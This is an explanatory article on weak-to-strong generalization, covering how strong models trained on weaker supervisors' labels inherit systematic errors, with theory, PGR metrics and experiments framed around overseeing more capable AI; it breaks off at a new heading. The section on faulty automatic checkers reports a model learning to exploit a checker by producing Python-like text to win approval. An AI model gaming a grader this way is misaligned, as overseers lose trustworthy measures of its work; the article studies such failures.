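# How strong AI models copy the systematic errors of weaker supervisors

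## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model is trained only on a less capable model's answers and ends up more accurate than that model. Researchers call the less capable model the weak supervisor, its answers weak labels, and the more capable model the strong student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the effect as "both counter-intuitive and common". The effect is usually incomplete. Some weak labels are wrong, and a student can learn from those too, and then make its supervisor's mistakes on questions the supervisor never labelled.

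### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers build large AI models in stages. During pretraining, an optimization procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model learns the regularities in a huge and varied body of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of information but is not specialized for any particular task.

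Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for one purpose, such as reading radiological images. In supervised fine-tuning, each input has a label. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a loss function measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the label as a single number. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that number, whether or not the label is correct.

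Imitating the labels usually does little harm, because they come from a source at least as good at the task as the model. In distillation, a common technique, developers want a small student to imitate a more powerful teacher, so they train it on the teacher's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it used its reasoning model R1 to produce training material for smaller models. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is the weaker model, so a student that imitates it perfectly performs no better than the supervisor, despite being more capable.

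### The three-step experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup that most later work uses. The team, then at OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels, with the ground truth hidden from it. This is the strong student.
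3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The supervisor labels fresh examples in the first step because it could reproduce answers it had already received if it labelled its own training data. Its labels would then be more accurate than those it could give for new examples. For the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half, keeping related items (such as two questions about the same passage) together, then trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other.

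The experiment stands in for people supervising AI systems that surpass them. Developers now steer models largely by having people judge the outputs, but a person cannot reliably judge, for example, a million lines of complicated code. Replacing the person with a small model recreates that gap in ability in a setting where researchers have the right answers and can count the errors. The analogy is imperfect, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, cautions that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors are for today's large models.

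### Performance gap recovered

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Burns and colleagues ran a small side experiment on photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of test pictures correctly. The student was a much better network that had been pretrained without category labels. They kept its weights fixed and trained one simple classifying layer on top of it using AlexNet's answers. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same network trained on correct labels. It therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, a PGR of 41.5%.

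A second student in that experiment reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%. Its PGR was 57.8%, higher than the more accurate student's. PGR measures a student's performance relative to its own ceiling, so comparing students of different sizes also requires their raw accuracies.

A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) rounds negative values up to zero, which hides the worst outcomes. Because PGR measures only net improvement, a student that fixes ten of its supervisor's mistakes and adds ten of its own scores zero, the same as a student that copies its supervisor perfectly.

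The design has changed little since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat model with half a billion weights to supervise a base model with four billion, again with separate training data for each. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and got a PGR of 0.23. AI agents working to raise PGR on the same problem reached 0.97 after five more days. That figure comes from a small pair of models, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same study, reports that the agents' most effective method brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model.

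### The original tasks

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They used three kinds of tasks.

The first consisted of 22 public language datasets, including science questions, common sense, ethical judgments and the sentiment of short texts. The team converted all of them to two-way choices. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several items, each pairing the question with a proposed answer to be judged right or wrong. Half of the proposed answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. The weak labels here were soft labels, meaning the supervisor's probabilities, such as 70% "right" and 30% "wrong".

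The second task was chess puzzles. The model receives the moves of a game so far and must produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and the test set held 5,000 more. Here the weak label was a hard label, the one move that the supervisor rated most likely.

The last task was reward modeling, which companies use to train chat assistants. A reward model predicts which of two candidate replies to a conversation a person would prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used its own comparison data from ChatGPT. The "ground truth" in this task is whichever reply the human rater chose.

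### What happens at a wrong label

Suppose a supervisor judges proposed answers to science questions and tends to accept any answer that repeats words from the question. One training item asks which organ pumps blood around the body, and the proposed answer is "the blood vessels". The supervisor labels it "right". The student then trains on that label and can respond to it in three ways.

The strong model can override the weaker model's incorrect label. After training, it still outputs "wrong" for this item because what it learned in pretraining and from the other labels outweighs one bad example.

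The student can memorize the item by learning to output "right" in response to details unique to that question and answer, such as their exact wording.

Or it can learn the rule behind the label, and accept answers that echo the question.

| | The mislabelled training item | A new question whose wrong answer echoes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override | judges correctly | judges correctly |
| Memorize | repeats the mistake | may still judge correctly |
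| Learn the rule | repeats the mistake | repeats the mistake |

Memorizing and rule-learning look the same on the training data but differ on new inputs. A memorized response depends on the details of one example. A new question about planets lacks those details, so the student gives the answer it would have given anyway. Memorizing may change the student's answers to very similar questions, but it doesn't have to. A rule gives the same output wherever its condition holds. If the supervisor errs whenever a false answer echoes the question, a student that has fully learned the rule must err on the same inputs, including ones that neither model saw in training.

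"Error copying" here means that the strong model makes the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs because it was trained on the supervisor's labels. This excludes many shared mistakes that have other causes. For example, two models pretrained on the same web pages may learn the same misconception about the causes of the seasons, and the strong model would then give the wrong answer even after training on correct labels.

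Burns and colleagues distinguish memorizing from copying in a similar way. They point out that a student model can lose accuracy by fitting its supervisor's errors before it finishes one pass through the data. At that stage it has trained on each example at most once, so memorizing particular examples is a poor explanation for the drop in accuracy.

### Random and systematic error

A student model can learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors on new examples only if those errors follow a rule. A clerk who types up paper questionnaires and occasionally hits "yes" instead of "no" makes random errors, because nothing on the form predicts which entries will be wrong. A postal worker who reads every handwritten 1 with a long upstroke as a 7 makes systematic errors. A colleague who watched the postal worker could predict which envelopes would be missorted, and a new recruit who learned by copying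 the sorted piles would pick up the same habit.

The theory of label noise expresses the difference with a function, η(x), the probability that the label on input x is wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the main models. In the simplest, random classification noise, η is below one half and the same for every input, and each label flips independently. Other models let η vary with the input. It may be higher near the boundary between two categories, where examples look alike and labellers make more mistakes. Many of these models still require η to stay below one half everywhere, so that any label is more likely to be right than wrong.

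Labels from a trained model may exceed that limit. Diochnos notes that such a model may be biased on some part of the domain and give wrong labels there more than half the time. A supervisor that always outputs its most probable answer is an extreme case. It gives the same input the same label every time, so η is either 0 or 1 for any given input, and a supervisor with 80% accuracy always mislabels the same 20% of inputs. Strictly speaking, none of its errors are random. Some follow patterns too complex for a student to learn from the data it has, so for that student they are effectively random. Others, like the echoed words, are simple enough to learn.

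### Why students beat their supervisors at all

The training objective gives no credit for being right when the supervisor is wrong. For a two-way choice, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "right" and p the probability that the student gives. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p equals w. Perfect imitation is the best possible score.

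A hypothetical example shows how strongly training favors copying the supervisor's errors. In this example, the supervisor gives hard labels and is 80% accurate. A student that always puts 95% probability on the supervisor's answer has an average loss of about 0.05 (using natural logarithms). A student that always puts 95% on the true answer has an average loss of about 0.64, because its loss is high on the 20% of items where the label is false. The loss that training minimizes is therefore more than twelve times higher for the student that is right about every item.

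Strong students rarely just copy their weaker supervisors. Burns and colleagues found a positive performance gap recovered (PGR) in nearly every combination of student and supervisor. On language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. In chess, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when the two models were close in size. In reward modeling, it was only around 10%. Burns and colleagues wrote that "it is not obvious why this should happen at all," and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still calls the finding counterintuitive, because a student trained on a weaker model's labels could be expected to copy that model's errors.

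Strong students probably outperform their weak supervisors partly because of what they learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. A few thousand mostly correct labels may be enough for that. The amount of training also matters. They argue that straightforward fitting to unlimited weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero, whereas real students train on limited data for a few passes. This argument assumes that the student can reproduce everything its supervisor does, which is not true of every pair of models.

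## Why random errors cancel and systematic errors are learned

If the supervisor's errors follow no pattern, the best prediction of a weak label is usually the correct answer, so even a student that fits the labels as well as possible does not learn the errors. The same student does learn errors that follow a pattern, because the best prediction includes them.

### What a student learns from unlimited labels

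Take a two-way task and gather all the training examples that share the same input x. Suppose a fraction q of them carry the weak label "right" and the rest carry "wrong". If the student gives "right" a probability of p on this input, its average loss L over those examples is the cross-entropy formula given earlier, with q in place of w. The slope of that loss is

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope of the loss is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q and training pushes p toward q. The same is true for soft labels, with q as the average of the supervisor's probabilities.

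So the student learns how often the supervisor calls this input "right". When it has to commit to one answer it gives the more probable one, which is the majority label. Write η(x) for the probability that the weak label on x is wrong, as before. The majority label is correct if η(x) is below one half and false if η(x) is above it. With hard labels, this gives two different summaries of the same function:

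supervisor's error rate = average of η(x) over all inputs

student's error rate = share of inputs where η(x) > ½

The student's error rate can be far from the supervisor's, and it can be higher. If the supervisor's labels are wrong 51% of the time on 58% of inputs and always right on the rest, the supervisor's error rate is just under 30% and the student's is 58%.

The derivation needs unlimited labels, a student flexible enough to output q on every input, and training that continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

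Applying the formula also requires care about what counts as "the same input". If a supervisor always outputs its most probable answer, η(x) is 0 or 1 for every input, so the formula predicts a perfect copy. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) illustrates the problem using the example of a strong pretrained model trained on the outputs of very coarse rules. A student that only reproduces the rules minimizes the training loss exactly but learns nothing beyond them.

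For such a supervisor, it is more useful to treat x as a group of inputs that the student cannot tell apart, or has too little data to tell apart. Then η(x) is the share of the group that the supervisor mislabels, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Which inputs a student can tell apart depends on what it can represent.

### Three supervisors that are wrong 30% of the time

Imagine three supervisors judging proposed answers to science questions. Each mislabels 30% of the items, and the student could reach 100% with correct labels.

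One supervisor flips labels at random, regardless of the question, so its error rate η(x) is 0.3 on every input. The majority label is therefore always correct, and the student can reach 100% accuracy, although it puts only 70% probability on each correct answer.

Another supervisor mislabels all the chemistry items, which make up 30% of the total, and labels the rest correctly. A student that can recognize chemistry learns to give the false answer on those items, so it scores 70%, the same as its supervisor.

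The last supervisor mislabels chemistry items, which make up 20% of the total, with probability 0.8 and other items with probability 0.175. Its overall error rate is again 0.30 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175). Of every 100 items, 80 are outside chemistry, and the student corrects all 14 wrong labels there. On the 20 chemistry items, it repeats the supervisor's 16 mistakes and also gets wrong the 4 that the supervisor labelled correctly. The student's overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy on chemistry is 0%, lower than the supervisor's 20%.

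| Where the wrong labels fall | η(x) | Student accuracy in the limit | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over all items | 0.3 everywhere | 100% | 1 |
| On every chemistry item (30% of items) | 1 in chemistry, 0 elsewhere | 70% | 0 |
| Mostly on chemistry items (20% of items) | 0.8 in chemistry, 0.175 elsewhere | 80% | 0.33 |

Someone who knew only that a supervisor was 70% accurate could not say which of these students to expect.

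### How many labels it takes for errors to cancel

Random errors cancel only if the student sees enough labels for the correct answer to become the majority. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out how fast this happens. They define relative signal strength, which measures how clearly the noisy labels point to the true answer on a given input. In a two-way task where the truth is certain, it equals 1 − 2η(x), or zero where that is negative, where η(x) is the probability that the label for input x is wrong. If that probability is 30% for every input, the signal strength is 0.4.

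For a student that minimizes its errors on the noisy labels and ignores the fact that they are noisy, they proved a bound on the expected excess error, meaning the error beyond what the best possible classifier would make. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

excess error ≤ ε + (1/κ) √(V/n)

Here n is the number of labels and V measures the flexibility of the student. The signal strength exceeds κ on most inputs, and ε is the share of inputs where it does not. That share includes every input with a false majority label. More labels shrink the second term but do not help on those inputs. Zhu and colleagues also showed that no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 on a two-class task.

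The second term reflects the effect of random error. Raising evenly spread errors from 30% to 45% cuts the signal strength from 0.4 to 0.1, so the student needs 16 times as many labels for the same guarantee. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a strong model trained on 75 weak labels fitted all of them perfectly, but its test accuracy stayed close to its supervisor's. When it was trained on 2,000 labels, its test accuracy exceeded the supervisor's.

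When a task has more than two possible answers, students can tolerate far more random error, because the true answer only has to be the most common label. *Who Said What* (2017) reports an example with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of test digits. The researchers then changed each training label to one of the nine other digits with probability 0.5, and test error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. Even then, the true digit was still the most common label, with 20% of the labels against about 9% for each false one. The researchers corrupted the labels only once, before training, so the network never saw the same image with a new label and had to average out the errors across different images of the same digit.

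This tolerance depends on the wrong labels being spread out. If every mislabelled 3 were labelled 8, the correct label would lose its majority once half the 3s were mislabelled, as in a task with only two labels.

Human errors can also fall mostly below the threshold. Zhu and colleagues used a set of small photographs in ten categories, with human labels that were wrong 40.21% of the time. They compared the predictions of a classifier trained on clean labels with those of one trained on the noisy labels, and conjectured that the majority label was false on at most 4% of the pictures. A linear classifier trained on the noisy labels, using features from a pretrained image model, reached 95.71% accuracy.

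### When the answer is a number

A student that learns the most common label for each kind of item can avoid many systematic errors. If a supervisor mislabels a random 40% of chemistry items and 10% of the rest, its errors follow a pattern, but the correct label is still the most common in both groups. With unlimited training data, these errors don't reduce the student's accuracy. For numerical answers, a student that minimizes squared error learns the average label instead, so if the supervisor overprices every house with a garden by 5%, the student does too.

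Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give an exact formula for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The supervisor's answer is the true value plus a systematic error that depends on the input plus random noise. The student's expected squared error, compared with the true values, is

δᵀΣδ + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

where δ is the gap between the supervisor's coefficients and the true ones, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, τ² is the variance of the random noise, d is the number of input features and n is the number of labels (which must exceed d + 1). The first term is the supervisor's average squared systematic error, and it does not contain n. The second is the effect of random noise, which shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate.

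The formula also gives the dataset size below which weak labels train a better student than real outcomes, which are unbiased but often noisier. With 10 features, a systematic error term of 0.1, supervisor noise of 0.2 and outcome noise of 1, the supervisor's labels produce the better student when there are fewer than 91 examples. At 1,011 examples, a student trained on outcomes has an error of 0.01, while one trained on the supervisor's labels has an error of 0.102, of which 0.1 is systematic. If a developer mixes both kinds of label, the best weight on the supervisor's labels falls toward zero as the dataset grows.

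Sudjianto and Burakov tested the prediction on 231,521 credit card complaints to a US consumer agency. The task was to predict whether a complaint would end in monetary relief. A student trained on the probabilities of a simpler supervisor had the same decision cost as that supervisor, while a student trained on actual outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower. They point out that measuring how closely a student agrees with its supervisor cannot reveal inherited bias, since a perfect copy of a biased supervisor would agree with it completely.

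The fixed term assumes that the student can express all of the supervisor's systematic error. When it cannot, the student's error depends on the direction of that systematic error as well as its size. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a setting closer to language models. They model a system that infers a hidden concept behind each query and answers according to it. Alignment changes only how often each concept applies. The student trains on a mixture of the base model's data and weak labels, both of which are biased. They prove that, in a regression setting, the student does not converge to the target function however much data it gets. The size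 of the remaining error depends on the two biases.

This theorem assumes the bias, so it cannot establish how biased real weak labels are. It does show that more data of the same kind would not remove the error the bias causes. Somerstep and colleagues also analyzed label refinement, in which the strong model writes new labels using the weak ones as extra context, and found that it leaves an error that more data cannot remove. They describe a procedure that would converge to the right answer, but call it idealized and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

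### Experiments with constructed errors

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error patterns directly in an appendix to their 2023 weak-to-strong paper. They wanted to know what would happen if a student could easily imitate its supervisor, as future models may be able to imitate people.

They first tested a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly. They ran science questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features, which are long lists of numbers. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor used only the first k features and the student used more, so the student could match any supervisor by ignoring the extra ones. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples, then used them to assign hard labels to another 13,000 examples for training the students.

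The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors' answers on test questions much more often than the supervisors were right, a sign that they were learning the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the finite data and to a light penalty on large weights in the students' training.

They then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

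A third version added various amounts of random flipping to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, then trained a student with all the features on the result. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor's labels had been before the flipping. Training had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, as expected in the large-data limit. This is probably the clearest demonstration in the paper, because the same labels contained both kinds of error.

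If random errors cancel and systematic errors are learned, adding noise to a real supervisor's labels should not help a student avoid the supervisor's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues tried this with full fine-tuning. The students imitated the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

The next experiment compared six error patterns at one error rate. The baseline was an ordinary weak supervisor. For the other five, the team started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy, choosing:

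- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong model, when trained on correct labels, was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between error patterns, even though all six sets of labels were equally accurate. Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster than an ordinary supervisor's errors, while students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training. A language model can easily detect prompt length, so the longest-prompt labels resemble those of the chemistry supervisor that is always wrong on one recognizable group.

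In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"). The student could then match the weak labels by copying that verdict. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions had raised PGR to around 0.8 on the original tasks, but here PGR with that term averaged only 0.046 and varied widely between tasks.

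This experiment is an extreme case, because putting the verdict in the prompt makes even random errors predictable from the input, so they no longer cancel. A human supervisor's opinion doesn't normally come with each question, but a model that could predict that opinion accurately would be in nearly the same position, which is the case that worried the team. The team also cautions that the results with random flips are not very reassuring, because random noise is easy to generalize from and very unlike the errors human supervisors make.

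### Later comparisons at equal error rates

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of two error patterns on a small model that reads a message and picks one option from a list, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained the model on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 with clean labels. With no added errors, it scored 86.9%.

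They then replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Spreading the wrong labels evenly over the other options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Always using the option that the model trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. The same two changes lowered the accuracy of a much simpler classifier, based on word and character counts, by 6.9 and 10.1 points.

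With unlimited data, neither error pattern should cause any loss, since 80% of the labels on each option are still correct. The losses therefore reflect limited data or imperfect training. Differences in signal strength are at least consistent with concentrated errors doing more harm. At this error rate, on the dataset's twelve-way questions, the correct option leads its nearest rival by about 78 percentage points when errors are spread out and by 60 when they fall on one option. At 40% error, concentrated errors cut that lead to only 20 points, and the simple classifier lost 35.1 points, compared with 19.5 when errors were spread out.

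The model's confidence also fits the derivation, since a student that learns the probability of the weak label should become underconfident. Its confidence fell below its accuracy in every noisy run, by 12.3 points at 20% evenly spread errors and by 24.3 points at 40%, whereas the model trained on clean labels was overconfident. However, Khan and Misri also used some of the corrupted labels to adjust the model's confidence after training, and they did not separate the effect of this adjustment from the effect of training on noisy labels.

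Their evidence on accuracy also has limits. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and they used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. They never tried sending errors to a fixed but arbitrary option, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage came from concentrating the errors and how much from their plausibility.

Results on medical images are more mixed. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares students trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a pretrained model for biomedical images and text, with students trained on correct labels randomly corrupted to the same error rate. The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On tissue images (27.2% error) and skin lesions (20.5%), students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower than those trained on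 random errors. On chest X-rays (28.3%), they scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

The regression formula allows for such a reversal. A fixed model's labels contain little random noise, whereas random flips in a small sample have not yet cancelled, so a modest systematic error can do less harm. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the skin-lesion and X-ray comparisons both used 5,000 weakly labelled images and had opposite results. Systematic errors also differ in how much they harm a student, and some do less harm than the same number of random errors.

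### Errors in an automatic checker

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. Like a weak supervisor, the checker can make random or systematic errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faulty checkers for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final score. Systematically rejecting correct answers had much the same effect. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

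Wrongly accepting answers did far more harm when the model could learn what triggered the acceptance. The model's true score plateaued when the checker approved anything containing the word "Certainly", but fell almost to zero when the checker approved anything containing "python". The model had learned to write text resembling Python code and finish with an arbitrary number, whereas "Certainly" usually came before sound arithmetic.

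The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true value. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept errors only above the true value or only below it, the checker made fewer mistakes, but training went worse, probably because the mistakes all pushed the model in one direction.

A student trained on fixed weak labels does not choose its training inputs, so it cannot search for ones that its supervisor mislabels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers that the checker grades, and wrong answers that fool the checker become more common. The share of wrong answers that the two-sided checker accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. These results therefore show a more severe form of error copying, and their numbers do not apply to training on weak labels.

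*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. It also lists cases where random errors did damage. One language model collapsed when the checker's verdicts were reversed on 30% of questions, although theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. Another still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test with 40% reversed, close to its 75.85% without errors. In a separate study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

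Experiments with random flips can also make a checker look safer than it is. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares four ways of grouping random flips on coding problems, such as corrupting every test result for one answer together. It draws new flips each time the model returns to a problem, so no mistake on that problem lasts long. The paper notes that these experiments do not model a checker with persistent blind spots.

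## Which supervisor errors a student can represent

A student can learn an error only if its own features can describe where the error occurs. For numerical answers, the student inherits exactly the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express, and the rest disappears.

### The student as a projection

Suppose the task is to predict house prices. Fine-tuning a pretrained model takes little compute if we freeze its weights and train only a new linear layer on top. The frozen model turns each house into a list of features, and the student's prediction is a weighted sum of them. The student's class, S, is the set of all functions it can produce by changing the weights in that sum.

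Let f be the true prices, g the supervisor's predictions, and e = g − f the supervisor's error, with ‖e‖² the average of e² over all houses. With unlimited weak labels, a student that minimizes squared error learns the function in S closest to g. This function is the perpendicular projection of g onto S, just as the point on a floor closest to a lamp is the one directly below it. Two functions are perpendicular if their product averages to zero over all houses.

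Let P be the projection onto S and Q the part that projection removes, so that every function is the sum of its P part and its Q part. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Li and Cai derive the student's error as follows:

1. The student learns Pg, which equals Pf + Pe.
2. Its error is Pg − f, which equals Pe − Qf.
3. These two pieces are perpendicular, so the student's average squared error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖².
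4. The supervisor's average squared error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖².

The supervisor's and the student's total errors both include the expressible error, ‖Pe‖². The student's total does not include the inexpressible error, ‖Qe‖², but it does include ‖Qf‖², the error the student would have even if it trained on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖².

Suppose half the houses have a garden and, independently, half have an even street number. The supervisor's pricing has two errors that add together. One is $3,000 too high for houses with a garden and $3,000 too low for the others. The other is $4,000 too high for even-numbered houses and $4,000 too low for odd-numbered ones. In thousands of dollars, the supervisor's average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student's features are rich enough to express the true prices, and they include the garden but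 nothing related to street numbers. The street-number errors cancel within each garden group, leaving an average error of +3 for houses with a garden and −3 for the others. The student learns these average errors, so its average squared error is 9.

A student can inherit an error without having the feature that caused it. If three quarters of the houses with a garden had even numbers, and only a quarter of the others did, the garden would partly stand in for the street number, and the student would overprice houses with a garden by $5,000. The supervisor's average squared error would be 37, of which the student would inherit 25.

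### When the gain equals the misfit

In the first version of the example, the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by $4,000 on every house. The average squared difference is 16, which equals the student's improvement on its supervisor (25 − 9).

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this relationship. They call the average squared difference between student and supervisor the misfit, and they show that

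student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The bound becomes an equality if the student's class contains every weighted sum of its members, as it does when only a linear layer is trained. The student then improves on the supervisor by exactly the amount by which it failed to fit the supervisor's predictions.

The proof uses the fact that training ends at s, the point in the student's class closest to the supervisor g. If the true function f is also in the class, a small step from s toward f stays within the class and so cannot end closer to g. The angle at s between the directions to f and g must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The supervisor's error, which is the squared distance from g to f, is therefore at least the student's error (the squared distance from s to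 f) plus the misfit (the squared distance from s to g).

The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor, but it requires four things of the student and its training:

- Training minimizes squared error.
- The student's class is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the class is also in it.
- The true function is in the class, so the target is within reach.
- The student has unlimited weak labels and finds the best fit to them.

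Charikar and colleagues relax the last two conditions in a second theorem. If the closest function in the class has an average squared error of ε, and the student trains on n labels, the bound gains error terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Halving the n^(−1/4) term takes 16 times as many labels.

The relationship between improvement and misfit was tested on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility. The student was a 12-layer pretrained model, and the supervisors were 2-layer models with far less pretraining. Only a linear layer was trained on top of each model. Improvement and misfit were roughly equal.

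Their tables also show how loose the bound can be. On one dataset, the bound (the supervisor's error minus the misfit) was between 0.90 and 1.20 for eight supervisors, and the students' actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher. On the other two, the bound was sometimes negative, although a squared error cannot be. Choosing the supervisor with the lowest bound gave the best student on two of the three datasets. On the third, it gave a student with an error of 5.00, while another supervisor's student had an error of 3.84.

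A large misfit indicates improvement only if the student can represent the target. Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the one with poor features learned from the one with good features. The misfit then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same reversal occurred without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data. The 8-layer network had learned worse features than the 2-layer one, so the nominally stronger student became less accurate by disagreeing with its supervisor.

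### Equal supervisor error, unequal student error

The formula also explains the example from Li and Cai in which supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 or 6. Every function in the example combines two perpendicular directions, and the student can represent only one of them. The target has a component in the other direction, so the student would have an error of 2 even if it were trained on correct labels. The supervisors' error is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the student adds whichever of these lies in the direction it can represent, for a total of 6 or 3.

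| | Larger error in the direction the student cannot express | Larger error in the direction it can express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Part the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Error even with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error | 3 | 6 |

In the first case the student beats its supervisors by 2, and in the second it does worse than them by 1. Li and Cai prove that knowing exactly how large several supervisors' errors are and how they correlate with one another is not enough to determine which case applies. The student's result depends on how the errors relate to its own features, which those sizes and correlations don't describe.

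A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may therefore pick one that is not the most useful to the student. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they were structured. All their experiments use synthetic data and do not show how often this happens with real models.

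### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

Li and Cai show that a developer who has no correct labels cannot always tell whether the student is better than its supervisor, even with all the predictions from both models.

One construction uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or −½u − v. The inputs and both models' predictions are the same in either case.

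| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |

The student drops v in both cases. This hurts if the truth is ½u + v, because the term was correct, and helps if the truth is the opposite, because the term was wrong. Any method that uses only unlabeled data must give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More unlabeled data does not help, and neither does training more students on the supervisor's labels.

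The gain is no longer ambiguous if the developer knows that the student can represent the target. Everything the student fails to copy from the supervisor is then error, and the gain equals the misfit, which can be measured without correct labels. But the misfit measures only the error the student removed. The inherited error could be large or small, because the developer cannot distinguish a supervisor error that the student can represent from a different target.

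A developer can use correct labels to decide whether a student beats its supervisor, and may not need many. The developer only has to estimate a single average. The number of labels this takes scales with the inverse square of the gap between the two models and does not depend on how many features the student has.

### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

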